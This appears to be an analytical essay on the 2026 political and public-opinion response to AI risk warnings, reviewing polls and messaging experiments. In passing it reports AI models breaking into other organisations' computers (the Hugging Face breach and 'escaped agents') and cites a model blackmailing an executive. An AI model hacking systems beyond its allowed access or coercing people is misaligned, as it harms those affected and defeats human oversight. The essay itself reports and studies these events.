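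Trump rejected a slowdown, telling the United Nations on 22 September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." A week later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Because it didn't oblige anyone to slow down, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had argued against broad slowdowns, were able to sign it alongside Amodei and Musk, who had asked for one.

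The labs' later proposals dealt with the speed of progress more directly. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) describes a plan from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's results on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure was easy to game. The proposals were progress from July, when the employees were still asking for help to make a slowdown possible, but neither was binding.

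### What the breach and the resignation caused

Coxon's resignation can't have caused the Sanders–Casar bill, because the two lawmakers announced it five days earlier. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, but Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" that day, and the lawmakers unveiled it on 23 September. Someone who saw only the later coverage could easily have mistaken the bill for a response to Coxon.

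The breach is a much more plausible cause, since Sanders cited it in both his August letter and his September announcement. But he was already hostile to the industry and had called for a moratorium on data centres, so the breach may have given him a better argument for something he wanted anyway.

Coxon may have helped the bill win supporters, since he had urged researchers to speak up two weeks before several lab employees endorsed it on 23 September. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that they included Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe. But more than a thousand researchers had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" before Coxon resigned. Even with the new endorsements, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

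It is less clear what prompted Amodei's essay. It appeared four days after the resignation, but his two stated reasons for changing his mind were the breach and AI's growing ability to speed up its own development. OpenAI had been moving in the same direction. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had already quoted Pachocki on 6 September as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace". When Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, he said OpenAI had been discussing the subject "in recent weeks" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

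Amodei's stated reasons aren't conclusive, because a chief executive might not admit that a junior employee's resignation had forced his hand. paddo quotes him as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". I don't think the dates rule out a role for Coxon. His resignation probably affected when the essay came out and how many people read it more than it affected what Amodei thought.

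The wording of the White House accord suggests that the breach influenced it. The companies agreed to make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. The accord contains nothing like the temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities that Coxon had said might be needed to prevent a global race, but its outside auditor resembles a weaker version of Amodei's embedded evaluators.

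A bipartisan group of ten House members also cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills in September, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Coxon mostly prompted lawmakers to speak that week, but the breach gave them something specific to legislate about. Anthropic had already asked for a way to pause in June, before the breach, when Coxon was still working there or about to arrive.

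### Why the warnings of 2023 had less effect

The fame of the messengers can't explain the difference, because the warnings of 2023 came from more eminent people. Thousands signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Altman, Amodei and hundreds of researchers then signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Axios, by contrast, described Coxon as a low-level employee.

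The earlier warnings also had some effect. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including outside testing of their models before release, similar to what six companies promised in 2026. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and Trump revoked it in 2025. The larger differences in 2026 were that the heads of the leading labs publicly asked for a slowdown and members of Congress proposed banning superintelligence.

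Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models give researchers plenty of real misbehaviour to learn from. This argument about research is reasonable, but it also suits him, since Anthropic had only just released its first Claude model and a pause would have hurt the company. Lawmakers could also have used the extra time to write laws, which doesn't require a misbehaving model.

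Another explanation is that the danger was still hypothetical in 2023. By September 2026 three labs had admitted that their models had got into other organisations' computers, so a politician could demand action without first explaining a theory about future machines. The letters and bills that cite the incidents fit this explanation. So does Byrnes's view that some people would believe in the danger only after something had gone wrong, although the breach convinced some of them without the deaths he thought necessary.

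The public backlash that had grown since Hinton's resignation probably helped too. Leike's resignation in 2024 offers some support for this, because he had been far more senior than Coxon but attracted a small fraction of the audience. The comparison isn't perfect, since Leike mainly complained that OpenAI neglected safety, and he didn't warn that everyone might die.

Self-interest may explain why the labs' leaders changed their position. Alberto argues that two American companies now dominate the frontier, so they could slow down together with less fear of losing their lead. In 2023 most labs were still trying to catch up with OpenAI. Self-interest could explain Amodei and Altman's support, but it would not explain Cruz's alarm or why employees endorsed a ban on their employers' main project.

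The November 2026 American elections gave politicians another reason to focus on an unpopular industry, and possible presidential candidates were publishing their own AI plans. But according to Constantin, the breach also prompted calls for a slowdown in Berlin and London, where American elections can't have been the reason.

These explanations are hard to separate because more capable models, real incidents, public anger and an election all came within a few months. The best clue is Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism in June, when AI was already powerful and unpopular but no lab had yet admitted to a break-in. The chief executives' public support for a slowdown and the bill to ban superintelligence both came after OpenAI's admission on 21 July. This timing suggests that the incidents were the trigger, though models were also improving quickly that summer.

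## What opinion surveys show

Members of Congress who called for AI rules in September 2026 had good reason to think voters agreed with them, since large majorities told pollsters that AI companies should slow down or meet stricter standards. But Americans had grown warier of AI well before Jacob Coxon resigned, and few counted it among their most important issues.

### The trend before September 2026

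To measure changes in opinion, pollsters have to ask similar groups of people the same question at different times. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes such long-run data on AI as rare.

Quinnipiac University in Connecticut phoned randomly chosen numbers and asked adults whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 percent of the 1,562 adults interviewed expected more harm (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In March 2026, 55 percent of the 1,397 adults interviewed expected more harm (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

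The polls had margins of error of 2.5 and 3.3 points, so the margin for the difference between them is √(2.5² + 3.3²), or about 4 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the 11-point rise. Over the same period, the share who expected more good fell only from 38 to 34 percent, while the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent. Much of the rise may have come from people who previously had no opinion, and less from people who had expected more good.

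Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a series that Gallup runs with Bentley University, goes back further than Quinnipiac's polling and shows that opinion improved before it got worse. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac's 2025 poll came near the low point of worry, so its two readings alone suggest a steadier decline in opinion than the one that took place. Gallup's figure is probably so much lower than Quinnipiac's because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent did in 2026. Opinion changed the most among adults aged 18 to 29, where the share who saw more harm rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026.

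*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, which the Pew Research Center conducted in February with 5,119 adults. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent too slowly. Forty percent expected it to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected it to be good. The share who used chatbots had risen from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent, although Pew had changed that question slightly.

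Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. This seems to conflict with British evidence in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. In Britain, daily users of AI were the only group with more positive than negative views of AI companies (41 to 34 percent), while 76 percent of non-users had an unfavourable opinion of them. TechRadar suggests that people come to like AI by using it. But people who already like AI will also use it more, and in the United States hostility grew even as use spread.

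*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a leap in AI's abilities can make people less willing to accept it. The researchers surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 1,488 in summer 2023. They gave both groups the same definition of AI and asked about seven kinds of decision it might make. The share who found AI making these decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and the share who wanted humans to decide alone rose from 18 to 26 percent. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven decisions. But Swiss news coverage of AI roughly tripled during the boom, so people may have been reacting to the news more than to ChatGPT itself.

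### What Americans said in September 2026

Politico and the London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. These three groups make up 63 percent of respondents. Another 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent none, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*.

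Interia, a Polish news site, also reported that 63 percent of Americans saw a serious threat. That exaggerates the result, since the figure includes people who called the risk of human extinction "moderate", and only 37 percent chose one of the two stronger answers. But even a moderate risk of extinction is worrying. Someone filling in a questionnaire might well call Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent moderate.

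Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival, 38 percent of them very concerned. The words "could potentially" make that concern easy to agree with. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

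CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans generally wanted to slow development without stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

### How the wording changes support for a pause

The most striking support for a pause came in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, with 63 percent of Republicans in favour. The group published the poll one day after Coxon resigned, so most respondents probably answered before they could have heard of him.

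Other pollsters asked about slowing or pausing AI in different ways. One was Reuters/Ipsos, which finished surveying 1,277 adults on 20 September. The Straits Times reported the survey in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Pollster | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a bill that pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence | 68% support |
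| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Politico/Public First | Pause or continue developing more advanced models | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Few Americans seem to want AI companies to carry on as before, but support for a complete halt depends heavily on the other options a poll offers. Data for Progress found that 68 percent of voters supported a pause, but its question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so people who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 30 percent wanted to stop, and more people chose a milder option. Campaigners for a pause and lobbyists against one can therefore both cite accurate figures.

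Polls that campaigners publish call for caution, because a campaign can choose which questions to ask and has little reason to publicise answers that hurt its case. This applies even to a careful poll such as Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which appeared on the Future of Life Institute's website. It had a large sample of 2,000 adults, and the pollster disclosed its dates and methods. A campaign's polls are most convincing when an independent pollster gets a similar result with differently worded questions.

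Changing a question's wording doesn't always change the answers. In 2023 YouGov worried that its question had assumed AI could end humanity, and that earlier questions about a pause had primed people to be negative. It rewrote the survey and got almost the same result, with 18 percent of adult citizens very concerned about AI ending the human race and 28 percent somewhat concerned. People's answers on extinction may be more stable than their answers on policy, which depend on details that most of them have never had to consider.

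### Whether the warnings changed opinion

Two pollsters each asked a general question about AI before and after Coxon's resignation, and neither recorded much change. Quinnipiac found that 55 percent of people expected more harm than good in March and 53 percent did in September. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. This was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but a sample of 1,277 has a margin of error of at least 2.7 points. If the August sample was of similar size, a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance.

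A looser comparison also shows no sign of a sudden change. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The survey was by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. Pew's figure in February was 63 percent. The two questions offered different answers, since Pew let people say they weren't sure.

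This is surprising, because 69 percent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Perhaps most people who were inclined to dislike AI already did. Or the warnings may have changed people's views on extinction but not on AI in daily life.

Polls are poorly suited to testing the second possibility, because pollsters had not been asking about extinction regularly in the same words. Concern has probably risen, but the 27-point gap between YouGov's 46 percent in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 percent in 2026 doesn't measure by how much. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it could potentially threaten human survival. YouGov also surveys people online rather than by phone, as Quinnipiac does.

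August is too late to be a baseline for the Hugging Face breach, which happened in July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may provide a better one. The centre asked 1,330 adults about AI in February and March, then asked 1,320 adults the same core questions between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the breach. A third round would show how far opinion has moved since then.

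Even that wouldn't identify the cause, because the breach, the resignation, the executives' calls for a slowdown and the Sanders–Casar bill came so close together.

Concern was still high in October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, taken after the White House accord. Fifty-seven percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. One-third saw a high risk of human extinction, close to the 37 percent who had chosen the two strongest answers in Politico's poll a month earlier. The questions differed and the polls were just a month apart, so this is only rough evidence that the fear lasted.

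### Concern and priority

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) takes its title from the quarter of all respondents who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among those issues.

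These numbers imply that only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority, which is fewer than one in ten of those who expected extinction. Most of the 6 percent who prioritised AI therefore did not expect it to kill everyone, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If he is right, voters who now give AI a low priority could change their minds quickly after a crisis. The Argument's poll came before the breach, so the share of voters who prioritise AI may already be higher.

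Other polls are consistent with Jain's explanation. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. In the ABC poll, respondents were almost evenly divided on AI's effect on themselves but much gloomier about its effect on society.

Some people may also rank AI low because they see no way to influence it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator* but worried most about self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told the Associated Press. A voter can believe that AI will end in disaster and still choose a candidate based on rent or health care, because a politician seems more likely to help with those.

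A less flattering explanation is that many people who call extinction likely don't quite mean it. Answering a pollster has no consequences, and someone who feels uneasy about AI may choose an alarming option to express that unease. It would be odd for someone who sincerely expected everyone to die to put two other issues first. The polls don't show which explanation is right.

Questions about importance can mislead because people may call everything important. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Most also thought it highly important to protect the environment and grow the economy. People could give all these answers without having to give anything up. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards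 was more demanding because it included a downside, and 86 percent still supported requiring companies to meet independent standards even if this slowed AI development.

The public also worries more about AI hacking and job losses than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

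### Distrust of executives and belief in the danger

Distrust of AI companies and fear of AI are both common. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 percent were concerned about human survival. If people dismissed warnings because they distrusted the companies, that fear should be rare.

Nearly half of Americans, at a minimum, both distrust the executives and worry about human survival. Out of every 100 respondents, 74 distrusted the executives, and 27 were not concerned about human survival or gave no opinion. Even if all 27 were among the 74, the other 47 must have been worried. The true overlap is probably larger.

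Both attitudes are also common in Britain. YouGov's autumn poll found that AI companies were less popular than arms manufacturers, with 59 percent of Britons holding an unfavourable opinion of them. In a separate YouGov survey of 1,287 British adults, 75 percent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

Distrust of the companies doesn't seem to have surged in the United States before the warnings. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. In Gallup's surveys, the share with at least some trust in businesses that use AI fell only from 31 to 27 percent. In April 2025, over half of Quinnipiac's respondents said they didn't know enough to judge whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, and only 5 percent thought those leaders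 did. Many people may have formed an opinion of AI executives since then, and most of those opinions were probably bad.

Distrust may make the danger more believable. A person who thinks executives are reckless or greedy has good reason to worry about what they are building. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, a concern that makes little sense for someone who thinks the harm is just marketing.

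Only a quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents were unconcerned about human survival, so fewer than a quarter could have been dismissing the danger because they considered the warnings marketing. Some of the unconcerned must have had other reasons, such as confidence in engineers or a belief that AI is too stupid to be dangerous.

These findings don't rule out harm from distrust, because concern might have been even higher if people had trusted the messengers. Comparing concern among people who trust the executives and people who don't would help, but the two groups differ in many other ways. Only an experiment can show what happens when the same warning comes from a more trusted source.

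No major poll appears to have asked people directly whether they think the warnings are sincere. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a one-question survey from 13 November, comes close, but someone can think an executive untrustworthy in general and still believe him when he says he is frightened.

President Trump has called AI warnings a "hoax", but as a rough measure, the Politico poll suggests that most of his own voters disagreed. Adding up the answers gives 61 percent of his 2024 voters who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72 percent of Kamala Harris's. The ABC poll, with its stricter wording, shows a wider gap, with 24 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats seeing a high risk of extinction. Trump may have widened the partisan gap, but Republicans were already less worried in March,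 when 28 percent were very concerned about AI in general, compared with 49 percent of Democrats.

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, still finds the relative lack of polarisation over AI striking because Americans disagree along party lines about almost everything else, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. This relative agreement may not last. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to lack confidence in AI companies, but by February 2026 the share had risen to 65 percent among Democrats and fallen to 53 percent among Republicans.

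### Data centres

Americans oppose data centres about as widely as they fear AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent opposed building a data centre in their community and 24 percent supported it. The ABC poll found that about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them close to home. In an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams reported in September, about 60 percent supported limits on new data centres. Annenberg's summer survey found less opposition to local construction, at 49 percent, though 31 percent were strongly opposed.

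Quinnipiac gave opponents of a local AI data centre a list of three possible reasons. Seventy-two percent said electricity costs were part of their reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The list included no option for disliking AI itself, so the results don't show that the opposition is purely practical. A resident who fears superintelligence and a neighbour who fears a higher bill would both have said they opposed the data centre, so safety campaigners can't assume that either supports the other's cause.

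### Polls and online commentary

Online discussion can make the public seem more or less trusting of AI than it is. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Volunteers from a paid research panel labelled a sample, and language models classified the rest. Expressions of trust slightly outnumbered expressions of distrust.

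Americans would have seemed fairly comfortable with AI to someone who read only these forums, but furious to someone who read only the replies to Rob Pike's post. Many of the Reddit forums were devoted to AI products, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented. The posts were also mostly about whether a chatbot worked well, and a person can trust ChatGPT to explain physics without trusting the people who run OpenAI at all.

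Polls find less contempt for warnings about AI than hostile commentary suggests, and less enthusiasm for AI than the forums suggest. The typical American in these surveys distrusts AI executives, takes the danger seriously and wants development to slow down, but is mainly concerned with other issues.

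## What experiments on risk messages show

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other news, which the polls of September 2026 cannot do. Few researchers have run experiments on warnings about AI, mostly before the Hugging Face breach, but their experiments directly tested one of the critics' main claims.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style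 of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated various harms, including how capable AI was of causing them and how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the smaller rise in the third could have been chance.

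One result from the second experiment supports the critics. Among its 3,000 participants, half American and half British, those who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 predictions across the three experiments, so three or four would look significant by chance even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual significance threshold. They asked the question again in the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Based on the reported figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among Americans.

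*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes describing the concern of people who warn of extinction as "sci-fi doom", so she had no obvious wish to help them.

The main weakness of these experiments is that participants answered a survey straight after reading. People answering a survey can worry about two risks as easily as one, which is harder for a legislature. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the finding about individuals but regards the effect on institutions as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make readers care less about present harms, but they can't show how such stories affect a committee's agenda.

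### Human-like language and alarming content

Critics also commonly complain that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make AI seem more capable or more menacing than it is. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues edited neutral articles into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". They made similar pairs for recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Between January and May 2026, Americans recruited online answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, and answered again. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, leaving 815 participants.

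The researchers measured 13 attitudes, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans might lose control of it. The evidence favoured little or no difference between the two versions for 12 of the attitudes and was inconclusive for the other.

In one experiment, 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After reading them, people took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The researchers had worried that no text could change opinions in a single sitting.

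Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds that the articles changed opinions. It was about 147,000 for opinions on AI's effect on society and 37 for opinions on safety testing. For opinions on loss of human control, it was too close to one to show whether the articles had any effect, which is surprising because they were about catastrophe.

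The ratio makes the second of these shifts look more secure than it is. People answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of what people read. The question about society, by contrast, was identical both times. The researchers also reported the change among these 97 people without comparing it with the change among people who had read neutral articles.

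The content of a text about AI probably matters more than its verbs. However, the edited articles were calm explanations of how the technology works, and the researchers didn't test whether "the model blackmailed an executive" frightens readers more than "the model produced a threatening email".

### Believing a message and acting on it

A message can raise concern without giving people much reason to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Each question showed four of 18 messages, and respondents chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

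Trippenbach and colleagues explain this partly by people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, and they expect most people to dismiss a message as stark as "everyone dies". But in the experiments, people who read about catastrophe became more worried, which counts against that explanation. Some message also has to come last in a ranking, even if all of them are persuasive.

The two kinds of result are compatible, because someone can come to think extinction more likely and still find a threat to their children a better reason to write to a politician. This would fit the June 2026 poll in which most voters who expected extinction gave priority to other issues. But respondents in the message test only predicted what would move them, and the test didn't measure whether they signed anything. It also used just three messages per theme, so one badly worded message could spoil a theme's score,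 as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. Most of the team worked for organisations that want public action on AI, and they were arguing for the strategy that the test favoured.

### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave to the same anonymous survey before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. About 180 people came to the event, which was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

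The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people were choosing among seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 chose the same range as before.

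| How much people said they had already heard about the arguments | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The table shows the pattern one would expect if newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. But respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event. Those whose minds the talk had just changed might well have decided in hindsight that they had known very little, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest.

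The audience was also very unusual. People who spend an evening at a talk with this title are probably already interested in the subject. Their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. This self-selection makes the result a poor guide to how a random group of voters would respond, though the talk may still have had an effect.

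The lack of a control group makes it harder to know what caused the change. Outside news is unlikely, because only about an hour passed between the two surveys. Social pressure is more plausible, because everyone had just heard a case for danger when they saw the same question again and could easily guess how their answer might be expected to change. Anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Hoes and Gilardi's participants had less reason to feel it because the researchers compared separate groups. Another 40 people at Harvard answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who answered both, the average rise is too high.

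Soares was measuring the success of his own talk, which Kestin had moderated. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, especially since its opening summary gives the median and omits the much smaller rise in the average. However, Soares and Kestin did publish the average, the unflattering result for experts and a long list of limitations.

In an earlier study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) showed articles or videos about AI risk to 500 people in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had more effect than articles. The 6.8-point rise is close to the 6.4 points at Harvard, although the Harvard audience started with a far higher estimate. Georgiadis had no control group either, and worked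 for the Existential Risk Observatory, which exists to raise awareness of such dangers.

### Whether experts change their minds

None of the ten self-described experts at Harvard raised their estimate, which fits Steven Byrnes's prediction that experts learn little from demonstrations they can already explain. But eight of the ten didn't change their answer, and the two decreases could easily be chance. The experts had also come to hear an argument, not to watch a system misbehave. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts got more out of the objections, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than other kinds of AI would. The experts may also have heard Soares's case before.

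A larger group of experts also changed their views very little. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or research experience in AI and randomly gave each of them one of four readings. These were a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy mostly about other technologies, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after the reading.

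Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the readers of the news article responded much like everyone else. One reader of the warnings complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. About 90 percent of the people invited never replied, and they may have been more sceptical or busier than those who did.

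Only 21 percent of the AI experts Field surveyed were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with arguments about AI's dangers than from disagreement with them. But if unfamiliarity were the main reason, a good introduction should have changed more minds than these readings did. The correlation may also arise because people who already fear AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

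### Who gives the warning

No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about catastrophe from a chief executive, a departing employee and an independent scientist to see which is most persuasive. The answer matters a great deal in the dispute over marketing.

The closest experiment is about AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI's environmental effects, bad news, or nothing. They attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Bad news lowered the rating by 28.4 points when attributed to a scientist and 30.4 when attributed to a journalist. Good news raised it by about 20 points with either attribution. Bad news also made people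 a little more willing to support regulation.

The messenger made almost no difference to anything else the researchers measured, except people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2019 study of home heating by Hafner and colleagues with the same result. But neither a scientist nor a journalist has much to gain from persuading people that AI uses a lot of electricity. The experiment shows that two fairly disinterested messengers are about equally persuasive. It doesn't help predict how people respond when they suspect that the speaker stands to gain from persuading them.

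Research on other subjects gives some evidence of how much the source of a warning matters. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested warning labels on false news stories with 2,049 people. Labels from fact-checkers, the social media platform, other users and an AI all reduced trust in the stories, with modest differences between them. The AI's labels worked better than the others only among people who distrusted news organisations. The source of a warning may therefore matter most to people who already distrust the usual sources.

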